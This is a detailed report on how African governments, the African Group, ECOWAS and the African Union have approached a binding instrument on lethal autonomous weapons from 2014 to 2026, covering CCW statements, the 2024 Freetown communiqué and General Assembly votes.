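# African states and the proposed treaty on autonomous weapons

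## The Geneva talks and the first African positions, 2014 to 2023

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A remotely piloted drone is not one, because its pilot watches a video feed, picks out a particular truck and decides when to fire. An autonomous version would carry a description of what to attack, such as the shape and heat of an armoured vehicle, and would search an area and strike whatever matched. The people who launched it would know what kind of target it would hit, but not which one, when, or who would be standing nearby. UN documents usually call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, while campaigners call them killer robots.

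Since 2014, governments have discussed in Geneva, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whether autonomous weapons need their own laws. African governments have asked for new rules almost from the start, at first individually and later as a group, although fewer than half of them belong to the convention.

### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW is a framework convention that leaves the rules on particular weapons to protocols attached to it. Løvold (2026) counts five protocols in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, including one on blinding lasers and one on explosive remnants of war, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. To add a protocol, the states that have joined the convention, its High Contracting Parties, first agree on a mandate to negotiate, at their yearly meeting or at the Review Conference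 they hold about every five years. A group of experts then drafts a text, and a later meeting of the parties adopts it. The protocol binds only the states that accept it. Of the 128 parties in UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, the UN disarmament office's list of March 2025, 111 had accepted the protocol on blinding lasers and 99 the one on explosive remnants.

The parties take these decisions by consensus, which means that a text passes if no party objects. A single state can therefore block a decision, and one with doubts can let it pass by staying silent. *Stopping Killer Robots* (Human Rights Watch, 2020), a survey of 97 countries' positions, attributes to this rule the thin results of the early talks, in which Russia and the United States called a treaty "premature". At the April 2018 meeting, France, Israel and the United Kingdom joined them in rejecting any move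 to negotiate new law, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations.

The parties took up the subject in 2013 and held informal meetings in each of the next three years. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* notes that the group is also open to states outside the convention. These states can argue there, but they cannot join or block a consensus. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the experts disagreed from the beginning about whether existing international law is clear enough for these weapons or whether states need new, possibly binding, rules.

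### What "prohibition" can mean

Governments that want a "prohibition treaty" may want different things. A total ban on weapons that select and engage their own targets would cover both a warship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles while the crew watches and a small drone released over a town to find and kill men carrying rifles. The two-tier approach would ban the drone but allow the gun, subject to rules on how people supervise it. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed the best-known version of this approach in May 2021. According to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Shared Vision Forms Sound Basis for Creating a New Ban Treaty*, the Red Cross asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to regulate the others so that humans keep control.

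Many calls for a "ban" fall between these positions. Human Rights Watch, for instance, seeks a ban on weapons that lack meaningful human control, which requires people to understand, direct and answer for each use of force. Such a ban would probably allow the supervised naval gun, but would not by itself regulate how a navy may use it. Where an African text falls therefore depends on which weapons it would forbid and whether it sets any rules for the rest.

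### Who can speak for Africa

The UN lists 26 of its 54 African members as parties to the CCW. Egypt, Nigeria and Sudan signed the convention in the early 1980s but never ratified it. The other 25, including Ethiopia, Kenya, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania, Ghana and Angola, have done neither. South Africa is the only party among the continent's seven most populous countries. Nigeria took part in the 2026 talks as a signatory. Ethiopia and Kenya could still accede to the convention.

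Few African governments spoke for themselves. Eighteen of the 97 countries in the Human Rights Watch survey are African. African attendance was also low. Wareham's list of participants for April 2018 has 84 states, ten of them African.

A second channel is the African Group. In New York, this is the caucus of the continent's UN members. In Geneva, according to UNODA, the CCW's parties have formed their own regional groups, whose membership differs from that of similarly named groups elsewhere. An African Group statement at the CCW therefore does not necessarily represent all 54 African governments. Practice has been looser, since Namibia and Nigeria have both read out the Group's statements without being parties to the CCW.

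Nearly all African states also belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of some 125 countries, mostly from the global South, and the African Group's statements overlap with the Movement's. In October 2022 the African Group (2022) opened its statement on conventional weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, by aligning itself with the Movement's statement. African diplomats sometimes speak for the Movement, as Uganda's did at a CCW meeting (Non-Aligned Movement, 2024).

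### The first governments to ask for a ban

Algeria, Egypt, Morocco and Sierra Leone spoke in the first UN debate on autonomous weapons, at the Human Rights Council in May 2013, but none of them asked for a ban. Sierra Leone came closest by supporting national moratoria until states agreed on an international framework. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020) gives the date of each government's first call for a ban. Eight of the thirty countries on its list are African. The table combines those dates with the demands Human Rights Watch recorded.

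| Country | Called for a ban | CCW status | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 13 May 2014 | Signatory | Ban on acquisition, research and development, testing, deployment, transfer and use |
| Ghana | 16 April 2015 | Outside | Ban before the weapons come into use |
| Zimbabwe | 12 November 2015 | Outside | Pre-emptive ban; meaningful human control over military and dual-use weapons |
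| Algeria | 11 April 2016 | Party | Legally binding ban on acquisition, design, development, testing, deployment, transfer and use |
| Uganda | 17 November 2017 | Party | Pre-emptive ban; support for the Non-Aligned Movement's call for a binding instrument |
| Djibouti | 13 April 2018 | Party | Ban on fully autonomous weapons |
| Morocco | 22 November 2018 | Party | Ban, because a legal gap would invite development and acquisition |
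| Namibia | 24 October 2019 | Outside | Ban on fully autonomous weapons as incompatible with the laws of war |

Four of these eight governments, including the first three, had no say in CCW decisions. Ghana's delegate argued in 2015 that the weapons' proponents "believe they will not be the victims, but that others will".

Egypt and Algeria called for outright prohibition. They wanted to stop autonomous weapons as early as the research or design stage, and neither proposed a second class that states could keep under regulation. But Algeria wanted meaningful human control at the centre of the negotiations, which would have required states to decide which weapons the ban covered.

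Three other African governments wanted binding law but did not join the list of countries demanding a ban. South Africa called for a legally binding instrument to regulate autonomous weapons from April 2018 and stressed human control over the selection of targets. Zambia said in 2016 that "a ban must be on the table" and asked for treaty negotiations the following year. Sierra Leone expressed interest in a binding instrument. The other seven in the survey, including Botswana and Burkina Faso, had only voiced concern or supported further talks. By August 2021, Human Rights Watch (2021) listed 31 countries demanding a ban, but the only addition was Kazakhstan, so the number of African countries had not changed.

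### The African Group's terms in 2018

On 27 March 2018 the African Union and African states held a seminar in Geneva on working together on the issue. Two weeks later the African Group addressed the expert group. It said that weapons "that are not under human control should be banned" and recommended a legally binding instrument "at the earliest". It returned to the subject in August. Human Rights Watch names Benin as the speaker on both occasions, but Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), a speaker list kept by a disarmament organisation that follows the talks, has South Africa on 9 April and Benin on 29 August. The speaker list is more likely to be right, since Benin does not appear among the participants at the April meeting.

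An undated news report, ADR Daily's *Killer Robots are considered weapons of mass destruction*, quotes at length an African Group statement whose wording matches the April one. The statement is more careful than the report's headline. The Group wanted the weapons banned before they existed, a moratorium on their development and manufacture until then, and no obstacles to civilian uses of the same technology. Delegations had been using different phrases, such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Group said the name mattered less than the standard, which states should draw from treaties and customary law and treat as an obligation rather than a matter of goodwill.

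The Group cited an African text as its authority, General Comment No. 3 on the right to life, which makes any machine autonomy in selecting human targets subject to meaningful human control. In the statement, the Group presented this as something "African states agreed". That slightly overstates it, because General Comments come from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, whose members serve as independent experts, not government delegates.

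The Group's 2018 position was a binding ban on weapons outside human control, with a legal test for what counts as control. It did not call for a ban on all autonomy or for separate rules on weapons that would pass the test. The Non-Aligned Movement's working paper of March 2018 came closer to the two-tier approach by calling for a "legally binding international instrument stipulating prohibitions and regulations", although that phrase leaves open which weapons would be prohibited and which regulated. African states that belonged to both bodies could support both texts without contradiction. The Campaign kept group statements separate from its national list and encouraged governments to confirm them in their own name. Between 2018 and 2021, Djibouti, Morocco and Namibia were the only African states to do so.

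### Sierra Leone, Namibia and Nigeria in 2021

The parties had given themselves until the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, to produce results. That year Sierra Leone joined a cross-regional partnership, and in August it was speaking jointly with the Philippines, a few Latin American states and Palestine. The partnership had ten members by late September, and in December it appeared as the "Group of 11" in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). Sierra Leone read the group's statements on 2 and 3 December, and Nigeria, which had evidently joined since September, read one on 6 December.

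The ten had asked for a new legal instrument in a joint statement, which Stop Killer Robots' *Momentum towards a new legal framework* praised warmly. Sierra Leone's own statement was more specific, calling for a legally binding framework to fulfil Resolution 473, in which the African Commission had repeated its rule on meaningful human control early that year. Such a rule fits well with two tiers, since it prohibits weapons that cannot be kept under meaningful human control and regulates those that can.

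Namibia delivered the African Group's statement on 3 December. Eleven days later, Nigeria spoke for the Group at the Review Conference, as Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* shows. Speaker lists are good evidence of who spoke, but they give no evidence of what the speakers wanted banned or regulated, so they cannot show whether or when the Group moved from its 2018 formula to a two-tier one.

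By then the chair, Ambassador Marc Pecsteen of Belgium, had included the two-tier idea in his draft. He proposed a "two track" structure, with one track for unacceptable systems and another for systems that states should regulate to ensure human control. According to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), most states called for negotiations on a binding instrument, but the experts ended their session on 8 December without agreeing on a way forward. The cross-regional partnership, now thirteen states, whose African members were Nigeria and Sierra Leone, took the demand to the Review Conference, where the parties agreed to ten more days of talks in 2022. Human Rights Watch (2021) had already advised governments to start negotiations elsewhere if the conference failed, as states had done for landmines and cluster munitions.

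### From the 2022 lull to Nigeria's statement of 2023

Few African states spoke the following year. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2022 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2022) lists individual statements by Algeria, Morocco, South Africa and Côte d'Ivoire in the general debate, but none by the African Group. Venezuela, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement (2022), asked for elements of "new legally-binding provisions" and a stronger mandate for the experts. In October, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Lesotho and Namibia had been among the 70 states backing the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) in New York, where states can take part whether or not they belong to the CCW.

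At the next meeting of the parties, Nigeria delivered the statement of the African Group (2023) on the opening day, 15 November 2023. In allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation, cites it alongside the Group's 2026 statement as evidence that African delegations in Geneva want binding prohibitions and restrictions on the use of autonomous weapons. Because Hassen describes the two statements together, the description may not capture the exact terms of the 2023 one, but it suggests that the Group was still asking for binding law at the end of that year. At the 2023 meeting, Costa Rica spoke for Latin American, Caribbean and European states in support of a binding two-tier instrument, with both prohibitions and regulations, and called a CCW protocol one way to achieve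 it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

The parties then gave the expert group two more years to formulate, "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could begin drafting what a treaty might contain, but any party could still block the text, and the parties had not yet agreed that the result would be a treaty.

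## The Freetown conference and the African Union's response, 2024 to 2025

West Africa's two most populous countries, Nigeria and Ghana, had no say in the Geneva consensus because they were not parties to the CCW. Sierra Leone, which is a party, set out to bring such neighbours into the debate. On 17 and 18 April 2024 it hosted a conference in Freetown for the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), then a bloc of fifteen countries. It was the first African regional meeting on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *ECOWAS member states call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) appeared on 19 April 2024, although some accounts misdate the conference to 2025.

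### How Sierra Leone came to host it

The conference followed two developments at the UN in 2023. In July, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, and he repeated the appeal in October with Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. In December the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons, which instructed Guterres to collect the views of governments and others on the risks. Sierra Leone co-sponsored the resolution, and President Julius Maada Bio, who opened the Freetown meeting, credited his country with a pivotal role in drafting it in *Keynote Address by His Excellency Brigadier General (Retired) Dr. Julius Maada Bio* (Bio, 2024). Lansana Gberie, Sierra Leone's ambassador in Geneva and the conference's chief organiser, told Ighobor, in *Unregulated Autonomous Weapons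 Systems Pose Risk to Africa*, that the resolution supported Guterres's call for a treaty. His description went further than the resolution, which asked for views but not for negotiations.

Governments in other regions had already met. Latin American and Caribbean states had issued a communiqué in Belén, Costa Rica. The Caribbean Community had followed with a declaration in Port of Spain, and the Philippines had hosted a conference. On 4 April 2024 Gberie briefed the ECOWAS ambassadors in Geneva, and Costa Rica's ambassador described his country's efforts, according to The Calabash Newspaper's *Freetown to Host Inaugural ECOWAS Summit on Autonomous Weapons Security* (2024). The Centre for Accountability and Rule of Law, a civil society organisation in Freetown, helped with logistics. Fullah (2024), in *S/L Hosts ECOWAS Conference on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reports that the organisers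 had secured funding but does not name the funders.

*ECOWAS Adopts Communiqué on Use of Autonomous Weapons in Sub-Region* (Conteh, 2024) lists among the speakers The Gambia's foreign minister, Mamadou Tangara, and the ECOWAS commissioner for political affairs, peace and security, Abdel-Fatau Musah. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, sent a video message. Campaigners also took part, including Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, a group that lobbies for a treaty. He spoke on a panel about prohibitions and regulations, according to the group's own account, *Sierra Leone Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect*.

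It is less clear which governments adopted the outcome. The communiqué opens in the name of "representatives of ECOWAS Member States" but lists no countries and has no signatures. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger had announced earlier that year that they were leaving the bloc. A United Nations report (2024) describes ECOWAS's efforts to win them back during the one-year notice period, so they were still members in April and could have attended. Neither the communiqué nor the accounts by Conteh and Article 36 record their attendance. The communiqué is therefore good evidence of a regional position, but not of fifteen national ones.

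### What the delegates agreed

ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024) contains fourteen introductory paragraphs giving the delegates' reasons, followed by four commitments. The delegates began by saying that AI could support growth and improve lives if countries developed and shared it equitably. Otherwise, it could entrench inequality and foster "digital dehumanization", a campaigners' term for reducing people to data that machines act on. But the delegates made no commitment on sharing technology.

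Their main concern about weapons was the use of deadly force without meaningful human control. They called such control critical for upholding ethical, legal and humanitarian obligations, but did not define it. They wrote of force against "targets" rather than people, and did not adopt the Red Cross's proposal to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target humans.

The delegates asked for both prohibitions and regulations, known as the two-tier approach, but did not say which weapons belonged in each tier. They came closest in a paragraph "noting" Guterres's proposal, a verb diplomats use to acknowledge something without necessarily endorsing it. Guterres wanted to prohibit lethal systems that no human controls or oversees "and which cannot be used in compliance with" the laws of war, and to regulate all the rest. Read literally, the "and" limits the ban to systems that meet both conditions.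 An unsupervised gun that fired only on warships in an empty stretch of sea might comply with those laws, and states would then regulate it rather than ban it. Gberie later told Ighobor that the communiqué backed a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, which is a clearer line than the delegates had drawn.

They gave human rights law more room than it usually has in debates about weapons. The new rules were to strengthen humanitarian law, human rights law and international criminal law, and the commitment to negotiate refers again to the first two and to "ethical principles". This matters in West Africa because much of the region's violence falls short of armed conflict. Humanitarian law does not apply to such violence, but human rights law does, for example when soldiers put down a riot. Dersso (2025) similarly argues in *Submission of the African Commission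 on Human and Peoples' Rights' Focal Point* that those who use military AI in violence below the threshold of armed conflict must still respect human rights.

The ECOWAS text also gives evidence of the African Group's position in 2021, which that year's speaker lists leave unclear. The delegates recalled that the African Group had asked the expert group that year for a binding instrument "with prohibitions and regulations to ensure meaningful human control". If their account is accurate, the African Group had moved from its 2018 call for a ban to a two-tier position by 2021.

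In the commitments, the delegates promised to:

- support urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with specific prohibitions and regulations
- strengthen regional cooperation and advance common positions
- promote dialogue with international organisations, civil society and academia
- work towards a common regional position and carry it out together

The communiqué sets no deadline, and omits Guterres's target of 2026 even from the paragraph about his appeal. It also names no negotiating forum. Nakamitsu had urged the delegates to engage in the CCW's expert group, while Article 36 had told them it favoured the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The choice mattered most to members outside the CCW, such as Nigeria and Ghana. Rahel Hassen writes in allAfrica that the communiqué "could not secure a clear negotiating mandate", though a regional conference had no power to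 grant one.

The communiqué is a political declaration, without provisions for ratification or entry into force. It does not legally oblige an ECOWAS member to vote for a treaty or to keep autonomous weapons out of its own army. Musah had urged West African leaders to adopt rules to discourage the use of such weapons in the region, but the delegates did not promise to do so.

### Why Sierra Leone wanted a treaty

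Bio's security argument was that autonomous weapons are easy to copy and pass on, that insurgents, terrorists and criminals could therefore acquire them, and that such groups would use them to destabilise governments in already fragile societies. All three claims were forecasts, and Bio did not mention any armed group that had such a weapon.

There is evidence for a weaker version of the argument. Both Dersso and Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025) report that Islamic State's West African branch has used armed drones. The two sources are not independent, since Dersso is the founding director of Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa. Armed drones are not necessarily autonomous, but the reports show that a West African armed group can obtain and use new military technology, which makes Bio's forecast more plausible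 without confirming it. Musah went further, saying in Freetown that weapons capable of attacking from the air without human control were already in use, but Conteh reports no example.

If armed groups can easily build these weapons themselves, a treaty between governments will do less to stop them. It could still cut off finished systems from state factories and arsenals, which would matter most if the targeting software were harder to build than the drone. The Freetown delegates listed trade and transfer among their concerns but did not specifically ask for a ban on transfers.

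Sierra Leone's history gave the speakers stronger evidence. The country fought a civil war from 1991 to 2002, and Fullah reports that Foreign Minister Timothy Kabba cited its experience of armed violence when he briefed the press. Gberie told Ighobor that Bio, a former army officer, had been among the first peacekeepers sent to Liberia in the early 1990s. In the communiqué, the delegates wrote that inadequate regulation of arms trafficking and weapons systems had made the region's conflicts worse. This claim about the past gives West Africans a reason to distrust any weapon that spreads without controls, but it does not address what autonomy would add.

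Hassen, in allAfrica, cites more recent figures on drone killings: a UN count of more than 1,630 civilians killed in Sudan between January and October 2026, at least 57 killed in Ethiopia's Tigray region in 2022, and 23 killed in Somalia in 2024. Hassen adds that these incidents do not establish autonomous targeting.

Bio and Gberie also feared an arms race. Gberie told Ighobor that military powers dislike losing their own soldiers, so weapons that spare them would make it easier to start wars. He said money would go to arms manufacturers instead of peacebuilding, and the most militarised countries could inflict violence with impunity. Militaries are already investing in autonomy, but the claim that this will lead states to go to war more often is a prediction.

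The arguments about accountability and ethics depend less on forecasts. Gberie pointed out that humans chose the targets of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, so it was easy to say who was responsible. In his view, an autonomous weapon breaks that link. A critic could reply that someone still decides to launch the weapon and could be tried for it. Gberie would then need to show that commanders cannot fairly answer for a particular strike when they did not know whom or what the weapon would hit. Bio was more cautious, saying the weapons raised serious questions about accountability. He also found the prospect of machines making life-and-death decisions "deeply troubling", an objection that would stand even if the weapons were accurate and never reached West Africa.

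Bio gave a different kind of reason for hosting the conference, saying that West Africans should help to shape global norms and "not be mere recipients, targets or beneficiaries of them". Kabba likewise told delegates that ECOWAS owed it to its people to initiate an African position, according to This Day's *Sierra Leone hosts first regional conference on autonomous weapons* (2024). These are arguments for taking part in the negotiations, whatever the treaty ends up prohibiting. Bio added that he did not oppose advanced technology, and cited his government's directorate for science and innovation.

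### The African Union's requests for a common position

Alhaji Sarjoh Bah, director of the African Union's Conflict Management Directorate, also spoke in Freetown. According to the African Union's text of his speech, *Remarks by Dr. Alhaji Sarjoh Bah* (Bah, 2024), he proposed adding lethal autonomous weapons to "the ECOWAS Convention", presumably the bloc's 2006 treaty on small arms. That would have created a binding regional rule without waiting for the Geneva talks, but the delegates did not include it in their commitments. Bah also wanted a comprehensive continental position on these weapons, and suggested that Sierra Leone use its seats on the UN Security Council and the African Union's Peace and Security Council to promote regulation.

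The African Union Peace and Security Council, the Union's fifteen-member body for dealing with conflicts, held its first meeting devoted to AI on 13 June 2024, eight weeks after Freetown. The *Communiqué* (2024) from that meeting, the Council's 1214th, requested two common African positions, one on how humanitarian law governs AI in armed conflict and one on AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development. It also requested frameworks to oversee the "responsible integration" of AI in military operations. It did not mention autonomous weapons, a treaty on them or the Freetown communiqué. The Council focused on how African armed forces and peacekeepers should use AI rather than on what states should forbid, which had been the delegates' concern in Freetown.

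Ministers returned to AI at the Council's 1267th meeting, on 20 March 2025. Youssouf (2025), in *Statement of H.E. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, Chairperson of the Commission*, told them that unchecked AI would amplify Africa's existing threats, such as armed conflict and terrorism, through disinformation, cyberattacks and "even autonomous weapons". He said terrorist groups were already misusing AI, but his examples were propaganda and deepfake videos. His proposals included strong AI regulation and better AI for counterterrorism, but not a weapons treaty.

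According to Amani Africa's *March monthly Digest 2025* (2025), the ministers repeated the request for a common position on AI and asked for an African Charter on AI with a section on its peaceful use. They also wanted to raise awareness of the misuse of military AI by non-state actors. The digest lists no decision on a treaty. It criticises the Council for failing to follow up its own earlier requests, including requests for a study of AI's effects and rules on military use. However, one of the Council's requests had led to an advisory group on AI, which had met for the first time two weeks earlier.

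Dersso wrote about military AI that year as the commissioner in charge of the AI study at the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Union's human rights body. He argued that peace and security are a right of peoples under the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, and that states have a duty to prevent military AI from contributing to conflict. He wanted regulation to cover mining as well as battlefield use, because military AI depends on minerals such as cobalt and lithium, which are abundant in Africa. He called for transparency, accountability and human control, but did not propose a ban on any class of weapon.

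The common position on AI was still unfinished when ministers met for the African Union Peace and Security Council's 1339th meeting on 16 April 2026. In the Council's *Communiqué* (2026), they asked officials to "expedite the finalization" of the position and the study, and to submit both for the Council's consideration. They advocated rules for AI that respect humanitarian law and meaningful human control, and expressed concern about "the potential weaponization of AI", but again did not name autonomous weapons. Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the day before the meeting, reports that the advisory group had discussed the common position in Nairobi in December 2025.

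The African Union has requested a common position on AI three times but has not adopted one. These requests do not quite match Bah's proposal in Freetown, which was for a continental position on autonomous weapons themselves. The Council has adopted a common African position before, in January 2024, on how international law applies in cyberspace. In June 2026, Dersso and Habu suggested in *From Optimism to AI Realism* that the Council give greater consideration to autonomous weapons. In November, according to Hassen, the Union still had to secure a common negotiating stance.

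## Votes and statements up to the Review Conference, 2024 to 2026

The African Union had no common position for its members to take to the UN. The nearest thing to one came from the African Group, which spoke in Geneva for the African states that were parties to the CCW. In New York, every African government could vote on a yearly General Assembly resolution about autonomous weapons.

### How the African Group's demand changed

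The CCW's parties held a separate debate on autonomous weapons at their November 2024 meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024) lists only one African speaker in that debate, Uganda's delegate, who spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement. Algeria delivered the African Group's statement later that day, in the general exchange of views. The list doesn't include what the speakers said, so it doesn't show whether the Group still wanted a binding treaty.

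In October 2025 Guinea-Bissau's ambassador, Samba Sané, read the African Group's statement on conventional weapons to the First Committee. Its cover is dated 2024, but Sané chaired the Group in October 2025, as the heading of another statement by the African Group (2025) confirms. Most of the text concerned small arms, and only one of its seventeen paragraphs dealt with autonomous weapons. The Group used that paragraph to stress "the centrality of human responsibility" and recall the Secretary-General's call for a binding instrument by 2026. It did not make that call itself or ask for negotiations.

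In March 2026, the African parties to the CCW highlighted their support for a legally binding instrument, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots. They also backed negotiations based on the "rolling text", the draft elements that the expert group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had been revising since 2024.

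Algeria spoke for them again on 31 August, when the expert group opened its last session. It called the draft "a sufficient foundation for negotiations on an instrument". It said that states could settle their remaining differences during those negotiations, and that the Review Conference in November should adopt a negotiating mandate. The source for the statement is a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), whose key sentence matches the delivered text that Automated Decision Research quotes.

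The Group also wanted to keep the draft's combination of prohibitions and restrictions, and it asked that human judgment come before control and inform it. An operator who can call off a drone has some control over it even without checking who is in the area, but the Group's wording would require someone to judge the situation first, and the controls would then carry out that judgment. The United Kingdom preferred the draft's phrase "control and human judgment", which does not put judgment first.

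But the Group also said that the rules should not constrain the "lawful development, acquisition and use of technologies" that states need for security and defence. In 2018 it had wanted a moratorium on developing and manufacturing autonomous weapons until a ban was in place, and had asked to protect only civilian technology. The word "lawful" limits the new clause, since a weapon prohibited by a treaty would no longer be lawful for its parties. The clause still protects African armies that may want to buy weapons that the treaty would regulate rather than ban. It also fits the Group's October 2025 statement, which reaffirmed every state's sovereign right to acquire, make and trade conventional arms.

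Between October 2025 and August 2026, the demand for negotiations therefore hardened from a reference to Guterres's appeal into a request for a specific decision at a specific meeting, but the demand for a binding result did not harden. The August statement does not contain the words "legally binding", although Rahel Hassen, in allAfrica, cites it as a call for binding prohibitions and restrictions. The omission may have been tactical, since the expert group's mandate required it not to prejudge the nature of the instrument, the chair had asked delegations to keep to the text, and a group of mostly pro-treaty states led by Brazil also spoke only of "an instrument". Since 2018, the Group had softened its position on what the rules should forbid.

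### South Africa's amendment and the September report

After Algeria, South Africa aligned itself with the Group and proposed its own change to paragraph 25 of the draft. The paragraph described a lethal autonomous weapons system as one or more weapons, with integrated components, that can "identify, select and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. South Africa wanted to change "identify" to "positively identify". Its delegate argued that adding "positively" would provide certainty and reliability, and would help with the disputed paragraph on accountability.

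In military usage, positive identification means reasonable certainty that a target is lawful. It is sensible to require this of a weapon, but paragraph 25 defines which weapons the rules cover. Suppose a drone searches for armoured vehicles and mistakes a tractor with a hot engine for one. The draft would treat the drone as an autonomous weapon that has made an error, but under the amendment its manufacturer could argue that it cannot positively identify anything and is therefore exempt from the rules. The least reliable weapons would have the strongest case for exemption. South Africa clearly intended the opposite, and could have sought it by putting the requirement among the restrictions.

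The amendment seems to have failed. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained paragraph 25 on the last day of the session using the words "identify, select and engage", without the adverb. He also said for the record that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A missile fired at a particular formation of tanks chosen by its crew would not fit the description, but a drone sent to look for any tank in an area would, because the drone itself determines which tanks to attack.

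The parties stopped the clock on the evening of Friday 4 September and adopted the report the next day. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes nearly 130 countries agreeing on a definition as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Under the consensus rule, agreement means that none of them objected. Türkiye said it could join only on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and that the word "must" referred only to duties states already had. It added that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. The African Group had called an earlier version of the text a foundation for negotiations.

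The Group had also asked that last-minute changes not weaken the draft's core. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the adopted report "heavily watered-down". Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that supports new rules, but Türkiye's statement also shows that some parties thought they were conceding little.

### African votes in the General Assembly

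African governments have mostly voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, though a few have changed sides. The Assembly's First Committee votes on a draft each autumn, and all members vote again in plenary, usually in December. The table gives plenary votes for the first three years and the committee vote for 2026.

| Vote | All states: for, against, abstaining | African votes for | African votes against | African abstentions | African states not voting |
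|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152, 4, 11 | 39 | Mali | Madagascar, Niger, South Sudan | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | 51 | None | None | Benin, São Tomé and Príncipe, South Sudan |
| December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | At least 37 | Burundi | None | At most 16 |
| October 2026 (committee) | 163, 5, 9 | Most | None | Burundi, Republic of Congo | Not listed |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the votes recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). For 2025, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists every state that opposed the text or abstained, but not the 16 that did not vote. If all 16 were African, 37 African states voted in favour, but the true figure is almost certainly higher. The two abstentions in 2026 are the ones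 Hassen names.

Not voting is poor evidence of a government's view. Sierra Leone co-sponsored the 2023 resolution but did not vote on it that December. African yes votes rose from 39 in 2023 to 51 in 2024, in large part because more states voted. Nine of the eleven African states that had not voted in 2023 voted yes in 2024, and Mali, Niger and Madagascar switched to yes, which accounts for the whole increase.

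Mali and Niger had both voted no in committee in 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Russia also opposed that text, saying it was meant to undermine the CCW. Burundi, by contrast, voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and no in 2025, then abstained in 2026. Hassen calls the abstention a positive shift, which is true compared with the 2025 vote but not with the earlier yes votes. Burundi also opposed two other resolutions on military AI on the day of its no vote, so its objection was probably not specific to autonomous weapons. The Republic of Congo had voted yes in 2023 and 2024.

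The resolutions also became more demanding. In 2025 the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 draft, L.37, called on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems" (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Egypt, Nigeria and Sierra Leone co-sponsored the draft.

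Support held up as the request grew stronger. Committee votes are the fair comparison, because attendance differs in plenary. L.37 received 163 yes votes in committee. The committee had approved the 2024 text by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), and the 2025 text by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). A yes vote does not necessarily mean support for a treaty. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions while resisting new binding law, and first voted no in 2025.

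### Three counts of African support

On the day Algeria spoke for the African Group, Brazil read out a similar joint statement, which called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations within the CCW and endorsed the two-tier approach. Of the 39 parties Brazil named, only Cameroon, Lesotho, Mozambique and Sierra Leone were African, though Nigeria associated itself with the statement as an observer. African support could therefore be counted as 26 states from the Group's statement, five from Brazil's, or most of the continent from the vote on L.37.

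Four countries show how this happens.

| Country | African Group statement, 31 August | Brazil's statement as read out, 31 August | L.37, 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Covered as a party | Named | Co-sponsor |
| Nigeria | Not covered | Associated as an observer | Co-sponsor |
| Egypt | Not covered | Not named | Co-sponsor |
| Burundi | Covered as a party | Not named | Abstained |

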